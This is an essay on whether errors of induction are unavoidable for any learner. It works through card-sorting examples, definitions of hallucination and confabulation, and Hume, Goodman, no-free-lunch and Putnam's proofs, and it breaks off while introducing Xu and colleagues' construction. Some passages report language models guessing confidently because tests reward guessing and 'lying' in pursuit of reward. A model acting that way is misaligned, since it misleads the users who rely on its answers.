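# Are Errors of Induction Unavoidable for Any Learner, Human, Animal or Machine?

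## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Its conclusion can be false even when every observation is true. For example, a child who has heard "walked" and "jumped" may wrongly infer "goed". A language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) seems to do something similar when it gives a plausible but false date of birth. Some researchers conclude that such mistakes are inherent in learning, so no improvement to a brain or a program could remove them. Others reply that the mistakes look alike but have different causes.

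A game with sixteen cards illustrates the difficulty. Each card shows one object, which is red or blue, square or triangular, big or small, striped or solid. The dealer sorts the cards into "yes" and "no" by a rule the learner must work out. The learner has seen four cards sorted so far, and at least four simple rules fit how the dealer sorted them.

| Card | Dealer's answer | "Red" | "Square" | "Red and square" | "Red or square" |
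|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big red striped square | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Small red solid square | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Big blue striped triangle | no | no | no | no | no |
| Small blue solid triangle | no | no | no | no | no |
| Small red solid triangle | not yet shown | yes | no | no | yes |

The rules agree on every card the learner has seen and disagree about the fifth. Many other rules also fit. There are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, ways to sort sixteen cards into two piles, and 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, of them match the dealer's four answers. Exactly half of those put the fifth card in the yes pile. More examples would reduce the number of candidates, but for any card still face down, half of the remaining sortings would put it in one pile and half in the other.

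If the dealer had announced that every red card is a yes, the learner could have deduced the answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that in a valid deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, but the conclusion contains nothing that the premises did not. An inductive conclusion goes beyond its premises, which makes it both useful and fallible. The premises may still give good reason to believe it.

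A learner is anything that turns a finite set of experiences into responses to new cases, whether brain, animal or program. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, propose a similarly broad definition to cover organisms, machines and groups. They say a system learns when it processes information from its environment and, as a result, changes in what it can do and in how it reacts to that information. This definition includes simple memorisation, such as hearing and remembering that Paris is the capital of France. Errors of induction also require generalisation, which goes beyond the information received. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, note that "generalisation" can mean forming a rule, the rule itself, or applying it to new data. A learner that settles on the rule "red" after four cards has made no mistake about those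 cards, but may make one when it applies the rule to the fifth.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer "red" to "square". The term is neutral. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell used it in 1980 for any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their fit with the examples, and argued that fit alone never settles the choice. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) lists some of the biases Mitchell considered useful, including factual knowledge of the subject, a preference for simple rules, and analogy with rules learned earlier. It also extends his argument from computer programs to any inductive system. People therefore need a bias too, but it may differ from a program's. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) treats the huge quantity of data that language models require as evidence that they lack human-like biases.

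A learner's architecture is its fixed structure, as distinct from its data and what it is rewarded for. Architecture is one of several sources of inductive bias. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared it with another source, a network's starting weights (the values of its adjustable numbers before training), using the same sixteen objects that appear on the cards. They trained four kinds of neural network, including the transformer, the design behind most language models, to learn a concept from a few labelled objects. After five examples and 200 steps of training from random starting weights, accuracy ranged from 64 to 72 per cent on pictures of the objects. They then kept the same architectures but used meta-learning, which practises on many related tasks to find better starting weights. One step of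 training from those weights brought all four to between 82 and 86 per cent. Different architectures can therefore have much the same bias, and the bias of a single architecture can vary greatly with its starting weights. The bias helped because the new concepts came from the same family as the practice concepts. On problems far from their practice, all four architectures generalised poorly.

### Where an error can come from

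A wrong answer on the fifth card can have causes other than the tie between rules. The learner may be colour-blind and unable to represent "red", which is a fault of architecture. Someone may have put one of the four cards in the wrong pile, which makes the data bad. Or the dealer may pay a coin for every right answer and charge nothing for a wrong one, so that a learner with no idea does best to name a pile anyway. An error is purely inductive when the learner can see the colours, the examples are true and the payments are fair, but the evidence left several answers open and the learner's bias picked the wrong one. Causes can also combine, as when a learner lacks the evidence to know the answer and guesses because of the payment.

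Language models provide an example of each. Their best-known fault is hallucination, which means producing a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. No pattern connects people with their birthdays, so a model that hasn't seen a person's birthday can't infer it by induction from other people's, whatever the model's design.

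The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s failed for another reason. They chose each word by looking at only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model treats them identically. If the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind" and the two openings are equally common, the model will complete them wrongly at least half the time, however much text it has learned from. A model that uses more of the preceding words can avoid this error. Kalai and colleagues also describe errors that models copy from false statements in their training text, and errors encouraged by the way tests are scored. Most of the tests they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing earns a higher score on average.

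### Three versions of the claim

"Errors of induction are unavoidable" can mean three things. The possibility claim is that any learner that generalises would be wrong in some possible world. The rate claim is that, under stated conditions, any such learner errs at least at a certain rate. The common-cause claim is that induction causes all the errors actually seen in people, animals and machines.

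The card game proves the possibility claim for a small case. Whatever the learner answers on the fifth card, that answer is wrong under 2,048 of the sortings that match everything it has seen. The words "that generalises" are needed because, as Kalai and colleagues observe, a program that answers only from a fixed list and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would not hallucinate.

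The fact that a learner can err does not show how often it will. Suppose the dealer always sorts by colour and the learner favours colour rules. The learner will be right about the fifth card and all the others, although it would have failed under thousands of other sortings that the dealer never uses. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves something similar for language models. For some choices of which answers count as acceptable, every computable language model gives an unacceptable answer to infinitely many inputs. Yet with enough good training data, a suitable method and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, the probability of an unacceptable answer can be made as close to zero as one likes. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. A model that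 failed on all questions longer than a million characters and no others would fail on infinitely many questions, but its users might never ask one of them. The second result shows that possible errors need not be frequent, but it leaves open how often a model trained on ordinary data must err.

A rate claim can also be true while the common-cause claim is false. If the dealer tosses a coin for each card, every learner will be wrong, on average, about half of the cards it has not seen. One player might get half of them wrong for that reason. Another might have secretly watched the dealer sort the whole pack and then mixed up half of the answers in memory. The two players would have the same score even though their errors had different causes.

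Something like this happens in practice. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a base model (a model after its first round of training on text, before any later correction) to give false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The word was in the question, so the model had all the evidence it needed, and the lower limit on birthday errors does not explain this mistake. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and gets the answer right. Kalai and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to a poor model, and mention that such programs receive text in chunks of several letters.

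The common-cause claim also does not require a high error rate, because induction could cause every mistake that people and machines make even if those mistakes were rare.

In 1912, Bertrand Russell distinguished why people and animals come to expect what has regularly happened before from whether they have reasonable grounds for that expectation. This distinction makes the gap between the possibility claim and the common-cause claim easier to see. The possibility claim concerns the grounds, and a proof can settle it. The common-cause claim concerns what happens inside a brain or a program when it makes an error, so testing it requires observation.

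### Who holds which version

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) calls hallucination a "structural byproduct of intelligence" in an open world, where there are no bounds on the situations and tasks a learner may meet. Xu accepts that in a sufficiently restricted domain, more data and careful training can often make hallucinations rare or negligible. The argument therefore supports the possibility claim but does not imply any particular error rate.

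Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, goes much further. Barros's main hypothesis is that hallucination belongs to intelligence as such: whatever has to predict and generalise from incomplete data will hallucinate, whether it is a brain or a program. For the brain, Barros relies on the theory that perception combines expectation with evidence according to Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) × P(H)

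Here H is a hypothesis, such as "someone is standing among the trees", and D is the sensory evidence, such as a rustle. P(H), the prior, is how probable the hypothesis seemed before the evidence arrived. If a rustle is twice as likely when someone is there as when nobody is, a walker whose prior was 1 per cent should move to about 2 per cent, while the same rustle should move a frightened walker from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent. The prior is an inductive bias expressed as a probability. When it is strong and the evidence is weak, people may fill the gap with a best guess and see or hear something that is not there. In Barros's account, language models do the same with words, continuing with whatever is statistically likely when they lack a fact.

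Barros's essay is theoretical and reports no experiments. Barros compared 75 articles, 35 on people and 40 on AI, and sorted the errors they describe into sensory, cognitive, factual and contextual ones. Such a comparison can show that one description fits many errors, but not that one cause produces them. The mechanisms Barros lists for people include disturbed dopamine signalling and a failure to tell one's own inner voice from an outside one, and neither has an obvious counterpart in a program that predicts text. The essay also makes the stronger claim that a system that never hallucinates never infers. The card player who favours colour is a counterexample when the dealer sorts by colour, because the player infers on every new card and is never wrong. Barros suggests giving people and models similarly ambiguous prompts and comparing their patterns of error, which would provide evidence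 on whether the errors share a cause.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the common-cause view more bluntly, saying that the "confabulations" of language models are "exactly what people do". Confabulation, his preferred term, means filling a gap in memory with a false account, without intent to deceive. The cognitive scientist Marcus rejects this remark in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, and in *Humans versus Machines* attributes the models' errors to "a different underlying process" from human ones. He still thinks that present models would produce some falsehoods even with perfect data, because of how they generalise. One can thus believe that error is unavoidable for a whole class of machines and deny that people err for the same reason. Ilievski and colleagues take a position in between. They classify hallucinations as overgeneralisation, the application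 of a learned pattern where it does not hold, and say that people overgeneralise too, though in errors "of a different nature", such as stereotyping.

Other writers agree that the errors have a single source, but they don't think it is induction. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares language models to a schoolchild guessing on a multiple-choice test. On this account, people and machines both make these errors because guessing is rewarded. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a reply to Kalai and colleagues, argues instead that the transformer's architecture makes hallucination unavoidable. If that is right, a learner with a different structure might avoid these errors, whereas no change of structure would tell the card player what is on the other side of the fifth card.

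## Which mistakes count as errors of induction

Part of this disagreement is about words. Writers on AI use "hallucination" for an invented birthday, a wrong count of the letters in a word, and outdated news, but a single cause is unlikely to explain all three. The terms for faulty generalisation are more settled, and the card game illustrates the differences between them.

Suppose the dealer's rule is "red". A learner who settles on "red or square" after four cards overgeneralises, and will put blue squares in the yes pile. A learner who settles on "red and square" undergeneralises, failing to extend the pattern far enough, and will reject red triangles. Ilievski and colleagues describe the two errors in terms of the differences a model responds to. A model overgeneralises when it ignores a difference that matters and confidently makes a false prediction. It undergeneralises when a difference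 that should not matter, such as a small camera movement or a reworded question, causes it to make a mistake. The same mistake can be both. Ilievski and colleagues give the example of a program that tells oranges from avocados by colour alone. It would presumably call a green orange an avocado, extending the avocado category too far and the orange category not far enough.

Overfitting means learning the accidents of a sample along with its pattern. Suppose someone puts the small blue solid triangle in the yes pile by mistake. A learner who adopts the rule "red, or small and solid" to account for it fits all four cards, but will wrongly accept the small blue solid square. Overfitting can therefore cause overgeneralisation, but the two are not the same, because the learner who chose "red or square" overgeneralised from four correctly sorted cards.

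A learner can also do well on a test without generalising. Ilievski and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT did surprisingly well on every benchmark published before its release and much worse on those published later. Its training text had probably included the earlier questions, so its right answers were weak evidence of how well it could handle new questions.

### Hallucination and confabulation

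"Hallucination" has a narrower meaning in medicine. Langguth, Landgrebe and De Ridder (2025), in *Perceptual Disturbances and Disorders in the ICD-11*, quote the World Health Organization's definition: sensory perceptions "occurring in the absence of the appropriate (external) stimulus". Misperceiving something that is really there is an illusion. In the examples from *Visual Hallucinations in Serotonergic Psychedelics and Lewy Body Diseases*, a person who sees somebody sitting in an empty chair is hallucinating, while one who mistakes the chair for a crouching figure has an illusion. The walker who takes a rustle for a person therefore has an illusion too. *To be or not to be hallucinating* points out that the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, also excludes dreams and what people perceive while falling asleep or waking. A clinical hallucination need not involve a false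 belief, because the person may know that the perception is unreal, whereas a language model that gives a false date of birth makes a false statement with no perception behind it.

Several authors prefer "confabulation" mainly because of this mismatch. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with memory problems after damage to the front of his brain. Henry says, correctly, that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, although it has been thirty years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he says, falsely, that he adopted them. Henry is sincere, but he has no reliable memory to draw on and fills the gap with something plausible. Clinicians call this provoked confabulation because it answers a direct question. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* contrasts it with spontaneous confabulation, which occurs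 without any external prompt.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "hallucination" wrongly suggests that a language model perceives things and is conscious of them. "Confabulation" avoids both suggestions, though they concede that fewer people know the word. *Black Box Warning*, an article on the use of language models in treating infectious diseases, adopts "confabulation" because doctors know the term. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also prefer it for text, but think "hallucination" better suits speech-recognition programs, which sometimes transcribe words from silence or background noise. They limit both analogies to outward behaviour. However, "confabulation" implies a gap in memory, which fits the invented birthday but not a model that miscounts the letters of a word in the question.

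AI researchers, meanwhile, have kept widening the meaning of the older word, "hallucination". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one, and later writers used it for fluent falsehoods in general. These meanings can conflict. Suppose a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Because the reply contradicts the document but is true, it is a hallucination under the summarisation researchers' definition but not under the later one.

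Liu and colleagues therefore ask anyone who counts hallucinations to state a reference world W, which fixes what is true, and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. An output y, in response to an input x, is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard:

∃ c ∈ C(y) such that T<sub>W,P</sub>(x, c) = false

Here C(y) is the set of claims in the output, and T marks each claim as true, false or unknown. The definition makes it easier to compare measurements, but it does not separate errors by cause. Liu and colleagues intend it to cover faults in a model's internal picture of the world but not faults of planning. But the formula refers only to the output, so a deliberate lie would also satisfy it.

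Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences. Only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues would reserve the word for confident errors, which they divide into two kinds by repeating the question in other words and under other settings, without adding hints. The error is a "semantic illusion" if any version brings out the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychologists' experiments in which people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, similarly separate errors that a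 model makes because it lacks the answer from errors it makes despite having it. They found the second kind in every model and dataset they examined.

Researchers use "confabulation" almost as inconsistently as "hallucination". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick words. Their example is a model that sometimes names the right target of the drug Sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Under Kim and colleagues' test, the wrong answer would be a semantic illusion, because the model gives the right one on another attempt. De Boer and colleagues give the Moses question as an example of confabulation. Kim and colleagues' test can also count a lucky guess as knowledge. A model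 that makes thirty independent guesses at a birthday has about an 8 per cent chance of hitting the right date at least once, and if it does, its wrong answers would count as semantic illusions.

### Xu's three sources of error

Xu sorts errors by their source, which bears more directly on induction. The world may have changed since the learner formed its belief, as with someone who still thinks the capital of China is Chang'an. The learner may misremember something, like the many people who recall Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. Or the learner may choose a wrong generalisation when several fit its experience, as people did when they placed the Earth at the centre of the universe.

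Xu counts only misremembering and wrong generalisation as hallucination. Xu regards knowledge that is outdated because the world has changed as a different fault. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), however, follows a classification that lists outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination.

Xu considers misremembering correctable because the learner has already seen the facts, and there are only finitely many of them, so in principle one can keep adjusting the learner until its answers match them all. Wrong generalisations are harder to correct. New data can correct the learner about the cases they cover, but other cases always remain, and no finite experience guarantees that those will follow the same pattern. Training a second program to catch the errors can remove only some of them, because that program must generalise too.

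Xu also rejects the remedy of answering "I don't know" to everything outside the learner's records. He argues that a system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to say what 1 × 2 is. His point is stronger than this example, because the answer follows by deduction and a system that never used induction could still give it.

Xu's definition of hallucination does not cover exactly the same mistakes as induction. He leaves out some errors that induction produces, such as wrongly assuming that a capital is still where it used to be, which infers an unobserved present from an observed past. He includes misremembering, which concerns something the learner has already observed, though induction may contribute to that too. A child who has often heard "went" and still says "goed" contradicts its own experience, so the error is a failure of memory by Xu's test, but the child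 may be applying a general rule instead of the exception.

### Seven hard cases

One of Xu's illustrations shows how hard it can be to tell a changed world from a wrong generalisation. A farmer feeds a turkey at the same time every day, and the turkey comes to expect it, until the day the farmer slaughters it. The world changed if the pattern was "the farmer feeds me every day", but if the pattern was "the farmer feeds me until I am fat enough to eat", nothing changed and the turkey had chosen the wrong one of two rules that fitted everything it had observed. On either description, the turkey made an error of induction, because it drew a false conclusion about a new case from true observations.

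Induction only partly explains the guessed birthday. The model has learned from other examples that a birthday consists of a day and a month. That generalisation is correct, and it makes the answer look plausible. But other people's birthdays are no guide to this one, so part of the reason the model names a date at all must be what its training rewards.

If the model guesses every date with equal probability, about one guess in 365 will be right, even though the same process produces the right and wrong guesses. A test for an error of induction must therefore consider more than whether the answer is false. Philosophers of memory have met the same problem with confabulation. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, argues that a confabulation can happen to be true, for example when an experimenter persuades someone to "remember" getting lost in a shopping mall as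 a child and it turns out that this really happened. He defines confabulation by the unreliability of the process, while Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, defines it by the lack of a proper causal link to the past.

A wrong sum may or may not be an error of induction. Someone who adds 47 and 38, forgets to carry the one and gets 75 has not made an error of induction, since the numbers and the rules of arithmetic determine the answer. A language model that gives the same total may have made one, because its training text cannot contain every possible addition, so it has to learn a procedure from examples and may learn a slightly wrong one. Other questions have answers that the available information determines but that no practical amount of computing can find. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a coded message. A wrong answer there results from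 a limit on computation and would occur even if the learner had generalised perfectly from everything it had seen.

A lie is not an error of induction, because the liar has reached one conclusion and states another. Farquhar and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's "lies" in pursuit of a reward from confabulation, because a different mechanism produces them. A slip of the tongue is not an error of induction either, if the speaker means "Thursday" and simply says "Tuesday". The Moses question is less clear. Kim and colleagues suggest that associations between words can overpower what a model knows, and Moses fits a question about a biblical story nearly as well as Noah does. If that is how the mistake arises, the learner has misapplied a pattern it learned, even though it also knows the right answer.

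Copying a false belief faithfully from a source is not induction, because it adds nothing to what the source contains. A program that reproduces an almanac without weighing its reliability, for example, does not generalise when it repeats a wrong date. De Boer and colleagues call a model that copies a false belief "simply misinformed" and do not count the result as confabulation. But trusting a source can be inductive. A reader who believes the almanac's wrong date because its other dates have always been right has generalised from those dates.

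A drug-induced vision occurs because a chemical has disturbed perception. We don't need to suppose that the person inferred anything from past cases to explain it, unless perception is itself a kind of inference, as Barros holds.

### A misapplied pattern or none at all

These cases show that a learner can fail in two different ways when it goes beyond its data. It may misapply a real pattern, or it may answer where there is no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues call the facts in the second case arbitrary facts, meaning that the right answer to each question is drawn at random from the possible ones, independently of every other question, so knowing other answers doesn't help. They contrast this with errors caused by a poor model, such as one that can draw only straight lines but has to separate the points inside a circle from those outside. A better model would avoid these errors, because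 the circle is a pattern it can learn.

One way to tell errors of induction from errors about arbitrary facts is to ask whether seeing other cases would help. If the dealer sorts by colour, each new card is evidence about the rest, but if the dealer tosses a coin for each card, a learner who has seen fifteen knows nothing about the sixteenth. More varied examples, a better inductive bias or a different architecture can therefore reduce errors that come from misapplying a pattern. Where there is no pattern, the learner has to have seen the fact, look it up or decline to answer. Language models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, Kalai and colleagues observe, because their training text repeats it many times. Theorems that set a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts do not apply to a mistake like "goed", which comes from misapplying a pattern.

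Inconsistent answers alone do not show that there was nothing to learn. The model that gave three different birthdays was guessing, but DeepSeek-V3 also gave different counts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which can be worked out.

Some errors combine the two. A child who has never heard "went" cannot work it out, because no rule of English turns "go" into "went". The child says "goed", rather than some other wrong word, because of the real pattern in "walked" and "jumped".

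### Is the claim trivial?

If "error of induction" means any error a learner makes, then calling such errors unavoidable only means that learners make mistakes. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's definition comes close to being this broad, since he counted all non-deductive inference as induction. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this perhaps too inclusive, because perception and memory also go beyond the evidence but do not seem to work as induction does. If they count as induction anyway, the drug-induced vision and Henry's "four months" become errors of induction by definition, and the common-cause claim would hold for them regardless of the results of experiments on brains and programs.

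The objection succeeds against so broad a usage. Xu makes a related complaint about an earlier proof that hallucination is inevitable, which treated every departure from the correct answer as a hallucination. He imagines a tester who asks a model for 1 + 1. When the model answers 2, the tester insists on 3 and retrains it. When it then answers 3, the tester insists on 4. The model is wrong every time only because the tester keeps changing the required answer, so its errors are not evidence about how it generalises.

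A narrower definition avoids the problem. An error is inductive if the learner's evidence was true but did not settle the case, and the learner reached its false conclusion by extending what it had observed. This definition excludes the forgotten carry, the lie and the faithful copy, so evidence could refute the common-cause claim. The claim is already false if it covers every mistake people make, because people do forget to carry the one. Its defenders have to restrict it to particular kinds of error, such as overgeneralisation, fabrication and false memory. The possibility claim and the rate claim need no such restriction, since neither implies that induction causes all errors.

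The opposite risk is building the conclusion into the definition. Xu describes hallucination as a by-product of generalisation and leaves out errors that he thinks have other sources. Anyone who uses the word this way cannot then claim to have discovered that hallucinations come from generalising. How a particular error arose remains a question of fact. Henry may have inferred "four months" from what he knows about marriages in general. But *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes one theory in which confabulations are true memories placed in the wrong period. Henry had once been married for four months, and if he was remembering that time, he did not need to generalise.

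## Why no learner can be right in every possible world

The possibility claim holds for the fifth card because four true observations did not determine which pile it belonged to. Philosophers and mathematicians have argued that every learner that generalises is in the same position. Hume and Goodman argued that experience alone cannot tell a learner how to go beyond it. Later authors strengthened the case with proofs that construct, for a given learner, a world in which it fails.

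### Hume and Goodman

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what entitles people to expect the future to resemble the past. Textbooks usually give his argument in roughly this form:

1. Every inductive inference assumes that nature is uniform, meaning that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. Deduction cannot establish this assumption, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change.
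3. Experience cannot establish it either. To argue that nature will stay uniform because it always has been is to make another inductive inference, which is circular.
4. There is no other way to establish it.
5. Therefore induction has no rational justification.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume rarely used the word "induction" and gave rules for identifying real causes. Philosophers began to treat his argument as a distinct problem only in the twentieth century.

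The possibility claim needs only step 2. If nature could change without contradiction, it does change in some possible world, and a learner who relied on its staying the same is wrong there. The later steps concern justification, and a learner with no justification might still always be right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) add, in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, that by step 2 there is no contradiction even in supposing that induction usually fails.

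The philosopher Elliott Sober rejected step 1. He argued that although every inductive inference needs some assumption, it does not follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but no one woman is everyone's mother. John Norton's "material theory" likewise rests each induction on facts about its own subject. This avoids Hume's circle, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that each assumption then needs support from another induction, which needs its own assumption. Each of these assumptions is also false in some possible world.

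In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the assumption of uniformity would not be enough even if it were true. He invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date, say the year 2100, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every emerald examined so far has been green.
2. Every emerald examined so far has therefore also been grue.
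3. If observed regularities support their own continuation, the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally.
4. The two generalisations disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before 2100.
5. Therefore the observations, together with the principle that regularities continue, do not settle what colour those emeralds are.

Whether "grue" or "green" needs a date in its definition depends on which words a person learned first. Someone brought up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before 2100, otherwise green) would have to mention the date to explain "green".

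Numbers provide an example without invented words. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, imagine an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does it do to 0? The obvious rule, f(x) = x, gives 0. But the rule

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19,

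also fits all three observations, and it gives 9. One might prefer the first rule because it belongs to a small family, the 361 rules of the form ax + b. The second belongs to a family of 361 as well, made by adding x³ − 4x² to each of those. The second family looks contrived, but the preference for the first is an inductive bias, and the three observations did not supply it.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which count all the possibilities instead of relying on such cases. The theorems concern supervised learning, or learning from examples that come with the right answers, as the sorted cards do.

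A smaller pack, without the stripes, has eight cards, each red or blue, square or triangular, and big or small. The learner has seen five of them. Both red squares and the big red triangle went into the yes pile, and both blue squares went into the no pile. The small red triangle and the two blue triangles remain, and they can be sorted in 2³ = 8 ways. One learner continues the colour pattern and answers "yes, no, no" for these three cards. A contrary learner gives the opposite answers, "no, yes, yes".

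| Small red triangle | Big blue triangle | Small blue triangle | Errors of the colour learner | Errors of the contrary learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 2 |
| yes | no | no | 0 | 3 |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 2 | 1 |
| no | no | no | 1 | 2 |

Each learner makes 12 errors over the eight sortings, an average of 1.5 out of 3. Any other set of answers would have the same average, because one sorting agrees with it completely, three disagree on one card, three on two cards, and one on all three. Ebtekar and colleagues show that in general, with n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, k<sup>n−m</sup> labellings fit the evidence, and k<sup>n−m−1</sup> of them give a particular label to a particular unseen input. Here those numbers are 8 and 4.

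Wolpert concluded that all learning methods are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, a standard method, chooses the candidate that best predicts some held-back examples. By his reckoning, this is no more justified than choosing the candidate that predicts them worst.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies when a learner acquires its bias from earlier problems or inherits it through evolution. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that answers every number from 0 to 18 with a number in that range. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that answer with the same number survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors answer those three correctly. But if every possible rule was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will survive a new number on the fourth day. Selection helps with new cases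 only if the original population already favoured suitable rules.

Wolpert's conclusion is weak because it relies on an average that gives every sorting equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who observed that equal weights describe a random universe in which nothing can be learned. Unsurprisingly, no method does better than another there. Wolpert accepted that some methods do better in the real world, but held that anyone who relies on a method must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must first justify the equal weights, and that he has not done so.

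They therefore defend a weaker statement, which needs no average and is enough for the possibility claim. For any method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly although another such method does well. In the table, for example, when the dealer's answers are "no, yes, yes", the colour learner is wrong about every card and the contrary learner about none.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) also avoids averages, and instead compares how many worlds a method succeeds in with how many it fails in. The learner guesses each digit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s before seeing it, and succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. After its last mistake, its guesses match the rest of the sequence, so the method and a finite opening of the sequence determine the whole. Finite openings can be numbered one by one, so the sequences the method succeeds on can be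 too. The set of all endless sequences is too large to number this way, so every method fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. But a larger set is not necessarily more probable, and most of these sequences follow no rule that could be written as a program.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

It may seem unfair to fault a learner for failing in a world without a pattern. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that any learner that a computer could run also fails in some world that follows a rule. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the proof:

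1. Take any computable predictor, meaning a program that reads the digits so far and gives a probability that the next will be 1 and a probability that it will be 0.
2. Run it before there are any digits. The two probabilities add up to one, so at least one of them is no more than a half. Make that digit the first in the sequence.
3. Show the predictor this digit and run it again. Again choose a digit to which it gave a probability of at most a half, and continue in this way forever.
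4. These instructions could themselves be a program, since they only involve running the predictor and comparing two numbers. The sequence is therefore computable.
5. The predictor never gives the digit that actually comes next more than a half, so it never learns the sequence.
6. Another program, which follows the same instructions, predicts every digit with certainty.

In symbols, each new digit x<sub>t+1</sub> satisfies p(x<sub>1</sub>…x<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t+1</sub>) ≤ ½, where p is the probability the predictor gives that digit after the first t digits.

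The resulting sequence need not be complicated. A predictor going back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the probability of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of digits so far plus two. If ties go to 1, the construction begins like this:

| Digits so far | Predictor's probability of 1 | Next digit | Probability it gave that digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
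| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The sequence is 101010 and so on. Laplace's rule learns that about half of the digits are 1s but doesn't detect that they alternate. A programmer could add a check for alternation, but the improved program would still be a computable predictor, so it would fail on another sequence. A predictor with a good record can also fail, because the construction can start after a million correct predictions as easily as at the beginning.

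Putnam criticized Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam wanted such a logic to have a language rich enough for science and to give probabilities that people could work out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these demands still conflict. When the language includes arithmetic, a leading framework from 1982 gives probabilities that arithmetic cannot define. The most natural way of weakening that framework makes the probabilities definable, but no program can compute them.

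### The same construction for language models

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a similar construction for language models. They treat a model as a program that turns any string of text into another, and assume that each string s has exactly one correct answer, f(s). A model hallucinates, in their sense, if at every stage of its training it answers at least one string wrongly.

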